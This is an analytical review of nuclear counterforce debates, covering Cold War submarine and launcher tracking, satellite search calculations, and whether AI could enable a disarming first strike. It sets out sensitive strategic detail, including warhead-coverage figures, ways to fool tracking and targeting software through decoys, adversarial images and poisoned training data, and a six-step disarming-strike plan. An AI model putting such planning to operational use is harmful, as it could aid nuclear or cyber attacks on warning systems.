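If each weapon is easier to destroy, a smaller arsenal is easier to disarm. Lieber and Press therefore question further nuclear reductions, warning in their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), that more cuts "could be destabilizing." An agreement that limits only nuclear weapons reduces the number of targets while leaving each side free to improve its conventional missiles, missile defenses, submarine hunting and cyber operations. Their argument extends Schelling's point that a larger force can be harder to disarm, but it is a reason to choose cuts carefully, not to avoid them all. A treaty that removed accurate multiple-warhead missiles faster than hidden single-warhead ones could still make both sides safer.

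Some critics had argued that modern conventional weapons could destroy the same targets. In reply, Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, pointed out that the most powerful conventional bomb explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the smallest American nuclear weapon. The larger explosion leaves more room for error from bad weather, jamming or a target that has moved. They also conceded that, with enough time and motivation, many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy.

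Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepts the general trend but thinks the article it reviews may exaggerate the danger to hidden weapons. The article's evidence on submarines comes from the Cold War, because current capabilities are secret, and its analysis of North Korea's roads does not apply to countries as large as Russia or China. Ludvik also notes that stronger states have considered disarming small nuclear powers, but none has tried it in a crisis. Alliances, norms, geography and fear of conventional retaliation helped restrain them. That record is reassuring, but it comes mostly from a period when such an attack would have been harder to carry out.

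### How well the United States tracked hidden weapons

The Cold War evidence on tracking submarines is better than many strategists once assumed. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) assembled it from declassified histories, memoirs and interviews. Early Soviet missile submarines had to sail between Greenland, Iceland and Britain into the Atlantic to reach American targets. Microphones on the seabed could detect them from hundreds of miles away, because sound travels very far in one layer of the deep ocean. The microphones gave only a rough position, which aircraft and quiet attack submarines used to find the Soviet boat and follow it, sometimes for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the boats they were trailing.

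The Soviets responded in the 1970s with longer-range missiles, which let their submarines stay in defended waters near home. Those seas were too shallow for the same long-distance listening. The US Navy then tried to detect submarines as they left port, towed sensitive listening gear closer to Soviet waters and developed portable listening networks. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled knowing exactly where the Soviet submarines were. But his confidence was never tested in war, and the Soviet change of tactics had clearly made his job harder.

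Mobile missiles posed a different problem because a photograph of a launcher is soon out of date. In 1985, the year the Soviets deployed the road-mobile SS-25, President Reagan ordered an urgent program to attack such targets. Its stated requirement was the ability to destroy at least 50% to 75% of the force. An SS-25 traveled with command, fuel and security vehicles, which might all use radios. Analysts could learn the launchers' routes and hiding places by intercepting their messages over months or years. They could also rule out roads that could not bear an SS-25, which weighed more than 100 tons.

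The success of this effort is much less certain than that of the submarine tracking. Censors removed two pages on it from a declassified history by the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. Long and Green cite a Russian officer who describes American success in finding rail-mobile missiles, but he was relying on Western press reports. The 50% to 75% figure was a goal, and even reaching 75% would have left a quarter of the missiles. The United States also canceled the stealthy drone meant to watch the launchers continuously.

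Skeptics usually point to the 1991 Gulf War, in which aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without a confirmed launcher kill. Long and Green object that the Americans had not studied the Scuds' hiding places beforehand. Iraq also sent orders by landline and courier, which gave eavesdroppers little to intercept, and the aircraft carried conventional bombs that had to land close to a launcher to destroy it. Since then the United States has acquired stealthy drones, faster ways to locate radio signals and small ground sensors that can detect passing vehicles. These are good reasons not to treat the Scud hunt as a forecast, but they do not show that the new tools would find every launcher in a large, well-defended country. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular time.

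### Why a short gap is enough to hide

A launcher moving at speed *v* can be anywhere within a distance *vt* of where it was last seen after *t* hours out of sight. The area to search is therefore π(*vt*)², which grows with the square of the time. At 40 km/h, a launcher unseen for 10 minutes could be anywhere in about 140 square kilometers. After 30 minutes the area is about 1,260 square kilometers, nine times as large.

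In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) applied this reasoning to China's DF-31, a road-mobile intercontinental missile. Suppose an American submarine fires from 4,000 kilometers away, its warheads arrive after 14 minutes, and each can destroy a launcher within 2.875 kilometers. The attacker can destroy the launcher without knowing its exact location if the warheads cover everywhere it could have gone.

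| Launcher's speed | Warheads needed, average Chinese roads | Warheads needed, dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Li assumed a force of 20 launchers. Even if each took 80 warheads to destroy, the United States would need 1,600, slightly fewer than the 1,632 W76s then deployed on its submarines. Li concluded that movement alone would not save the missiles if the United States knew where they were when it fired.

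But if the last sighting is 30 minutes old at launch, a launcher has 44 minutes to move before the warheads arrive instead of 14, and the number of warheads needed rises almost tenfold. At 40 km/h on average roads, destroying the 20 launchers would take about 1,550 warheads instead of about 160. On dense roads it would take more than 3,100, which exceeds the 3,066 that Li counted on all American submarines and land-based missiles. The attacker would therefore need fresh locations for every launcher at the same moment.

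### Watching from orbit

Radar satellites seem suited to this because they work at night and through cloud. A radar in moving-target mode picks out vehicles by the slight change in frequency of the returning signal. Li tested a proposed American system of 21 such satellites and found several ways for a launcher to escape:

- Hills or three-story buildings beside the road would hide it for about three-quarters of the time or more, and a line of trees could hide it almost completely.
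- When it drove at right angles to the radar's line of sight, it would vanish for 36 to 100 seconds, long enough to get lost among other trucks at a busy junction.
- A flat-sided metal cover could deflect most of the radar signal. Reducing the launcher's radar reflection from 10 square meters to 0.2 would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 200.

China could also use decoys and move its missiles in peacetime, when it could choose the weather and the route. Long and Green fairly object that Li considered only satellites, not drones, intercepted communications or ground sensors. Together, these methods might fill gaps that would defeat any one of them alone, although drones and ground sensors first have to get into China.

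*Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021), a doctoral thesis at MIT, used computer simulations to examine whether satellites could track mobile missile launchers for an attack. The simulations covered the satellites' chances of detecting launchers, how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location grew, and the pattern of warheads needed to cover the possible locations. Tracking required 50 or more radar satellites, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that cheap or readily available countermeasures could defeat the system, and judged it unlikely to threaten the survival of mobile missiles.

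Lower launch costs barely change that price. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, put the cost of reaching low orbit at about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. They estimate that SpaceX's Starship could bring it down to $500. If 50 radar satellites weighed ten tons each, launching them all would cost about $750 million on Falcon Heavy and $250 million on Starship. The $500 million saving is less than 0.2% of a $300 billion program. Most of the fall in launch prices also came before MacDonald finished the thesis, since Falcon Heavy was already flying in 2019.

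Cheaper satellites could matter far more. At $300 billion for 50, each would account for $6 billion of the total. Fetter and Sankaran report that a Starlink communications satellite costs about $250,000 and a Planet SkySat imaging satellite less than $5 million. Radar is harder to shrink than a camera or a radio relay because it has to illuminate its own target and detect a faint echo. In Li's equation, doubling the range requires 16 times the product of power and antenna area. MacDonald's figure could become too high if manufacturers learned to mass-produce capable radar satellites, but the prices of communications satellites do not show that they have. More satellites would provide more viewing angles and make up for a weaker echo, but they would not detect missiles through a tunnel roof or, by themselves, distinguish a good decoy from a missile.

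Frequent pictures also aren't enough to track a mobile launcher continuously. Planet's 21 SkySats can photograph a given place about six times a day, and the company plans to raise that to 30. Even 30 evenly spaced pictures would leave gaps of 48 minutes, in which a launcher at 40 km/h could travel 32 kilometers. Software that recognizes vehicles and predicts their routes might narrow the search, but it wouldn't eliminate those gaps.

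### What the United States should threaten

China's growing arsenal has revived the argument over targeting, because the United States may want more warheads to target both Chinese and Russian nuclear forces. Acton (2023) argues in *Two Myths about Counterforce* that it should stop targeting them. Acton thinks so many Russian and Chinese weapons would survive an American first strike that it could not meaningfully reduce the damage to the United States. Threatening those weapons might also push Moscow or Beijing to use them early in a conventional war, and every increase in the American arsenal would encourage an increase in theirs.

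Defenders of counterforce reply that threatening cities is less credible and less lawful. An enemy may doubt that a president would destroy its cities when it could destroy American cities in return, a difficulty Nixon faced in 1970. *Proceedings November 2023* (2023), published by the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a US think tank, argues that a countervalue posture would weaken deterrence and require an exorbitantly expensive conventional buildup. It adds that Russia and China were expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernization, so American targeting cannot be the whole cause of the arms race. Four former officials whom Acton quotes argue that deliberately destroying cities would violate the law of armed conflict, and that authoritarian leaders care most about their military power, their political control and perhaps their own lives.

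The legal argument is strong against attacks intended to kill civilians, but it is less useful for distinguishing the actual policies. American rules allow strikes on military targets inside cities if commanders judge the military benefit large enough. The headquarters of China's missile force is in Beijing, and one of Russia's mobile missile bases is within 30 kilometers of central Novosibirsk. Acton estimates that a full American attack on the forces, leaders and industry that counterforce advocates want to threaten could kill tens of millions of Russians and perhaps more than 100 million Chinese. In the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press, who had earlier urged Washington to improve its counterforce weapons, call a counterforce-only doctrine "a costly fiction" for much the same reason. They want the United States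 to reconsider its ban on targeting civilians.

Acton rejects that too, and proposes aiming at conventional military forces and war-supporting industry. These targets don't fit the usual distinction between counterforce and countervalue. American plans probably include them already, so Acton suggests that planners could delete all the other targets. The options would run from a low-yield strike on an isolated base to the destruction of Russia or China as a functioning state. Large attacks would still hit cities, because much of the industry is there, but a president could order planners to keep expected deaths no higher than under current plans.

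Acton's claim that this would deter just as well is a judgment about foreign leaders, and nobody can test it safely. The proposal would give an enemy less reason to fire early for fear of losing its nuclear weapons, but it would also give up the chance to destroy missiles before launch. That chance matters little against Russia or China if Acton is right about how many weapons would survive. It matters much more against North Korea, where destroying a few launchers might save a city.

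## What AI adds to the hunt for nuclear weapons, 2018 to 2026

Acton judges that many Russian and Chinese weapons would survive an American attack, but that would stop being true if AI made launchers and submarines easy to find. Analysts who fear this make three claims. The oldest is that software can sort and combine sensor data fast enough to follow moving targets. Another is that AI can steer undersea drones that trail submarines. The newest is that AI could make research and manufacturing so cheap that a country with a large lead could buy satellites, interceptors and accurate missiles in bulk.

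### Following a launcher with many sensors

In the late 1980s, American researchers tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn (2018) describe that project in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND paper that was an early statement of the worry that AI could threaten the second strike. They wrote it after three workshops with nuclear and AI experts, who disagreed about whether AI could expose an enemy's launchers by 2040. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another, which included a prominent expert on software that generates realistic fakes, thought the defender could fool the AI.

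Even with perfect tracking, the attacker has to cover the whole area a launcher could reach during the warheads' flight, as in Li's calculation. Geist and Lohn calculated that with a ten-minute flight, covering one launcher would take three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76s. An attack on 100 launchers would need 300 W88s, with a total yield of more than 140 megatons. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could destroy the launchers with one or two warheads per launcher, and from a few minutes away even conventional weapons might work. But the enemy would see such forces gathering on its borders, and the opportunity to fire would last only minutes.

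Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, expects no single sensor to find the launchers. He predicts that drone video, phone tracking, security cameras and hacked computers will together provide frequent, stealthy contact, whereas Cold War satellites passed over only occasionally. AI would direct the search and extract locations from the results. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, compares this to a car insurer's phone app, which records a customer's speed, routes and left turns and can tell a parent's driving from a teenager's. The comparison shows how much a pattern of movement can reveal, but it is limited because drivers choose to install the app for a discount, while a missile crew can leave its phones at the base.

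Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy head of NATO who negotiated the New START arms treaty with Russia, predicts in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that new sensors and AI will expose mobile missiles, and perhaps submarines, in 20 to 25 years. She expects the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to lose this concealment at about the same time. But she concedes that aiming at many launchers while they are moving would be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible. Much of her evidence comes from commercial imaging satellites, which still leave long gaps between pictures.

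### Decoys, false data and missing examples

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made the opposing case in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group. They accept that AI is well suited to recognizing launchers. The United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. But they argue that the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as tunnels, decoy vehicles and netting over roads, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

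Parade photographs also show launchers at their most visible. The attacker needs examples of launchers hiding in a crisis, and these hardly exist. Bracken notes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles from their peacetime bases. Software trained on peacetime behavior would therefore have no examples of a full dispersal before the attacker had to rely on it.

Even a low error rate produces many false targets when trucks far outnumber launchers. Suppose an enemy has 100 launchers among a million trucks, and the software recognizes 99% of launchers while mistaking only one truck in 10,000 for a launcher. On average it finds 99 launchers and also flags about 100 trucks. At three W88s per target, the attack takes about 600 warheads instead of 300, and the software still has a 63% chance of missing at least one launcher. If the enemy adds 400 decoys and the software mistakes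 half of them for launchers, the attacker needs another 600 warheads. Watching each suspect for longer, with several kinds of sensor, would rule out many of the trucks, which is the best argument for Bracken's approach. The defender would then try to build decoys that behave like launchers.

A defender can also attack the software itself. Geist and Lohn describe experiments in which researchers altered images too slightly for a person to notice and made the software classify them as whatever the researchers chose. The method works without access to the enemy's system. A defender could also corrupt the training data, for instance by moving its launchers in misleading ways for years. A trick that worked once might work everywhere, and the attacker might discover this shared weakness only after firing. But the defender cannot test its tricks on the enemy's real software, so it may not trust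 them enough to feel safe.

AI can improve these tricks too. Lalwani cites Edward Geist, one of the two RAND researchers, who argues that AI could optimize military deception and offset advances in surveillance. Gottemoeller likewise expects new technology to strengthen concealment and decoys.

### Six requirements for a disarming strike

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that the expense of attacking nuclear weapons has protected them more than physics has. He lists six things an attacker must do together and suggests how a large lead in AI might make them affordable by the mid-2030s.

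| Requirement | Proposed method |
|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | Submarine missiles on low, fast paths that cover 2,000 km in ten minutes; cyberattacks that confuse or delay warnings |
| Find and destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites to find them, undersea drones to follow them |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy every silo | Fast, very accurate missiles |
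| Stop the missiles that survive | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Very small warheads that kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions |

Two of these methods conflict. Small warheads can replace large ones only if the attacker knows almost exactly where the target is. Geist and Lohn's figures imply that an attacker would need hundreds of kilotons per target against moving launchers, so the death toll would no longer be low.

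### Submarines, satellites and drones

Pimpale first considers searching for submarines from space. In certain conditions, radar can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, but wakes are harder to detect when a submarine goes deep and slow, as a hiding submarine would. Lidar, which measures reflected laser pulses, might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 meters, but only in clear weather. In a longer treatment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale concedes that no single technology would be enough.

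Neither kind of satellite can see under sea ice. Russian missile submarines are increasingly operating farther north in the Arctic, as Kaushal and Dolzikova report in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* (2025), a study for the British defense think tank RUSI. In a 2021 exercise, three surfaced through ice 1.5 meters thick. An attacker would need a separate system to search those waters.

Satellites also give only glimpses of a submarine, so Pimpale relies on undersea drones to keep track of it. AI could help a drone navigate and interpret the sounds it picks up without constant instructions, but the drone would still have to get close. Pimpale cites a Chinese magnetic detector, developed in 2017, with a range of 6 km. A drone carrying one would cover about 113 square kilometers, so watching 10 million square miles of ocean would take about 230,000 drones, even with no overlap between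 the areas they covered. American submarines patrol an even larger area. Drones are therefore practical only if something else has narrowed the search, or if they can detect a submarine as it leaves port, which would require them to operate in waters that the enemy's navy defends.

Winter-Levy adds that most undersea drones have limited endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. A navy can confuse them by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right when both sides advance together, but thinks a large lead in AI could change that. He estimates that the leading country could make its rival's submarines detectable within two to four years, while the rival would need at least five to seven years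 to build new ones.

That leaves a possible period of danger, but in that time the attacker would have to find every submarine at sea. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one escaped and fired them all, defenses that stopped 90% would still let 20 through.

### What cheaper production would buy

Pimpale's economic argument is based on the cost-exchange ratio, the cost of intercepting a missile relative to the cost of the missile, which McNamara had used to argue against missile defense. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender loses a spending race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while a rival without comparable AI still pays $1 million per missile, the defender wins easily.

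These prices are hypothetical, and the example depends on a hundredfold saving. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold. An interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile.

Even a tenfold saving is a lot to expect. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research, 21% to 22% on administration, and the remaining 31% to 51% on making and launching the product. If AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching by 68% to 80%. Pimpale argues that the price of parts includes other firms' research. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more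 than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Large savings are therefore plausible for some parts, but Pimpale concedes that much manufacturing knowledge is unwritten and hard for AI to automate.

The comparison also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. Pimpale gives existing American interceptors a 55% chance of success. At that rate, if failures are independent, four shots give a 96% chance of stopping one warhead. At $100,000 each, four shots still cost less than the missile. But if the missile also releases ten decoys that look like the warhead, the attacker has to shoot at 11 objects, which costs $4.4 million at four shots each. Most interceptors in low orbit will also be over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile launches.

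Winter-Levy thinks AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but points out that the software would need reliable data about decoys, which rivals have strong reason to hide or falsify during missile tests. Rivals could also avoid the interceptors with weapons like Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing to cross oceans by itself.

Cheap production still matters, because a rich country might accept a poor exchange ratio. Pimpale, in the longer version, imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At $1 million each, they would cost $100 billion, which a superpower could afford. For comparison, Winter-Levy says a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

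### Everything at once, without a rehearsal

Suppose planners see a 90% chance of blocking launch on warning, and separate 90% chances of destroying all the submarines, all the mobile launchers and all the silos. If these chances are independent, the attack has a 66% chance of succeeding at all four. Missile defense might intercept a few warheads after a small failure, but not a salvo of 200.

Pimpale's answer is a surprise strike in peacetime, when Russian and Chinese mobile launchers are mostly in their garrisons, bombers are at known bases, and only a few submarines are hard to find. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, and he estimates that leaders need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. This plan is more plausible than chasing dispersed launchers across a continent. But it would take months of preparation across several military services,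 and a single leak could lead the target country to disperse its launchers and submarines. Pimpale calls coordination by far the biggest uncertainty. The plan also works best outside a crisis, when a government has the least reason to risk nuclear war.

Planners could not safely rehearse a cyberattack on a rival's real nuclear command network, because testing malware there might look like the start of an attack. They would have to use a model based on what their spies knew. The network also has many backups. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American one, and some command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground. Even cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry letters from the prime minister that may order it. Winter-Levy still considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten the second strike, because even a short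 delay could help an attacker. Pimpale also doubts that hackers could disable warning systems outright, but thinks they could slow or confuse those systems using AI that finds software flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos model does.

Both sides in this dispute agree that the speed of AI progress could change the answer. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that very rapid progress might open "windows of vulnerability" before rivals could adapt. Better software for analyzing existing intelligence is especially worrying because the rival might never notice it, and it may arrive well before the mid-2030s. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) quotes technologists who warned in July that AI companies "could be close to automating AI research." New satellites and interceptors would be hard to hide, and Pimpale expects even satellites to take a year or two. A sudden, secret breakthrough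 would therefore have to work with the sensors already in place, which leave many of the gaps that launchers and submarines use.

### How fear changes nuclear forces

Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works fully. The threatened government still has weapons to fire, and the fear of losing them makes it more willing to strike first.

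Most of the ways to protect a threatened force make accidents more likely. Launch on warning leaves less time to recognize a false alarm. A government that fears losing its communications might let lower-ranking officers launch, and one that fears being tracked by satellite might drive its launchers faster or cut their radio contact. Sending every launcher out of its garrison would make the force harder to hit, but Bracken warns that doing so in a crisis could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

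A larger arsenal avoids some of these dangers but leads to an arms race. In 2019, US intelligence forecast that China would double its nuclear forces, and Bracken suggests that this buildup may have reflected Beijing's respect for AI-directed search. That is a guess about motive, and China had other reasons to expand its arsenal.

A frightened government could also attack the source of the threat. It could destroy a rival's satellites to open gaps in surveillance for its own launchers to move through. Pimpale lists ways to slow a rival's AI, including disrupting its chip supply, corrupting its data, sabotaging training runs and bombing data centers, and warns that bombing would probably start a war. These measures work only before the rival's lead becomes overwhelming, so the government would have to act before it knew how large the lead would be.

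Such fears can shape a country's nuclear policy even when no rival can disarm it, as in Russia's case. RUSI's summary of the Kaushal and Dolzikova study identifies a perceived growth in American counterforce as one of two trends driving Russian nuclear strategy, with effects on Russian policy since 2020. That year Moscow dropped language about flexible nuclear use and listed any ballistic missile launch against Russia as grounds for a nuclear response. Kaushal and Dolzikova call this "essentially a hair trigger posture," although they think the American threat was "arguably not real." They also see Poseidon and a new hypersonic weapon as insurance against a first strike.

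The fear was about accurate missiles and missile defenses, and barely involved AI. Not everyone shared it, as the commander of Russia's missile forces regarded the danger as distant. Kaushal and Dolzikova infer part of the link between fear and policy from timing and military journals. Still, if weapons with well-understood limits could produce this reaction, secret software whose abilities outsiders can't measure could produce a stronger one.

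### Which limits could work

Geist and Lohn propose verifiable agreements to keep suitable strike weapons a set distance from mobile launchers. Longer flights would force the attacker to use more warheads. Inspectors could check land-based missiles, which Kaushal and Dolzikova say could reach Moscow from eastern Germany in five minutes. But checking the positions of American missile submarines would expose the submarines.

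Gottemoeller suggests a pledge not to target second-strike forces, supported by information exchanges and limits on technology. Nobody can verify a targeting plan, so the pledge would depend heavily on those limits. Pimpale mentions caps on satellites, interceptors and the computing power used for military research, but doubts that the leading country would accept them, reasoning that only its rival would benefit. This argument underrates how much the leader would also benefit if its rival felt safe enough to wait out a false alarm.

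Limits on interceptors look the most useful of these caps. Interceptors have few civilian uses, and without them an attacker would have to destroy almost the entire enemy arsenal in the first strike. Limits on sensing are harder to justify because radar satellites also help verify treaties. A useful cap would also have to stay below the 50 or so satellites that MacDonald thought necessary for tracking launchers. Limits on computing would be the hardest to enforce, because a satellite photograph of a data center does not show what the machines inside are doing.

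Arms Control Today calls for a binding promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, automatic barriers against escalation by AI, and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Human control would guard against a machine's mistake but would not give a frightened leader more time. Governments will give up prompt retaliation only if they trust their weapons to survive an attack, and the governments that most need to give it up are the least confident that their weapons would survive.

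Winter-Levy and Lalwani favor steps that governments could begin without a treaty, such as searching nuclear command systems for flaws that AI could exploit, keeping crisis communications open and avoiding talk of AI as a wonder weapon. Fixing those flaws would close the route to a disarming strike that they find most worrying, though it would not make submarines harder to find.
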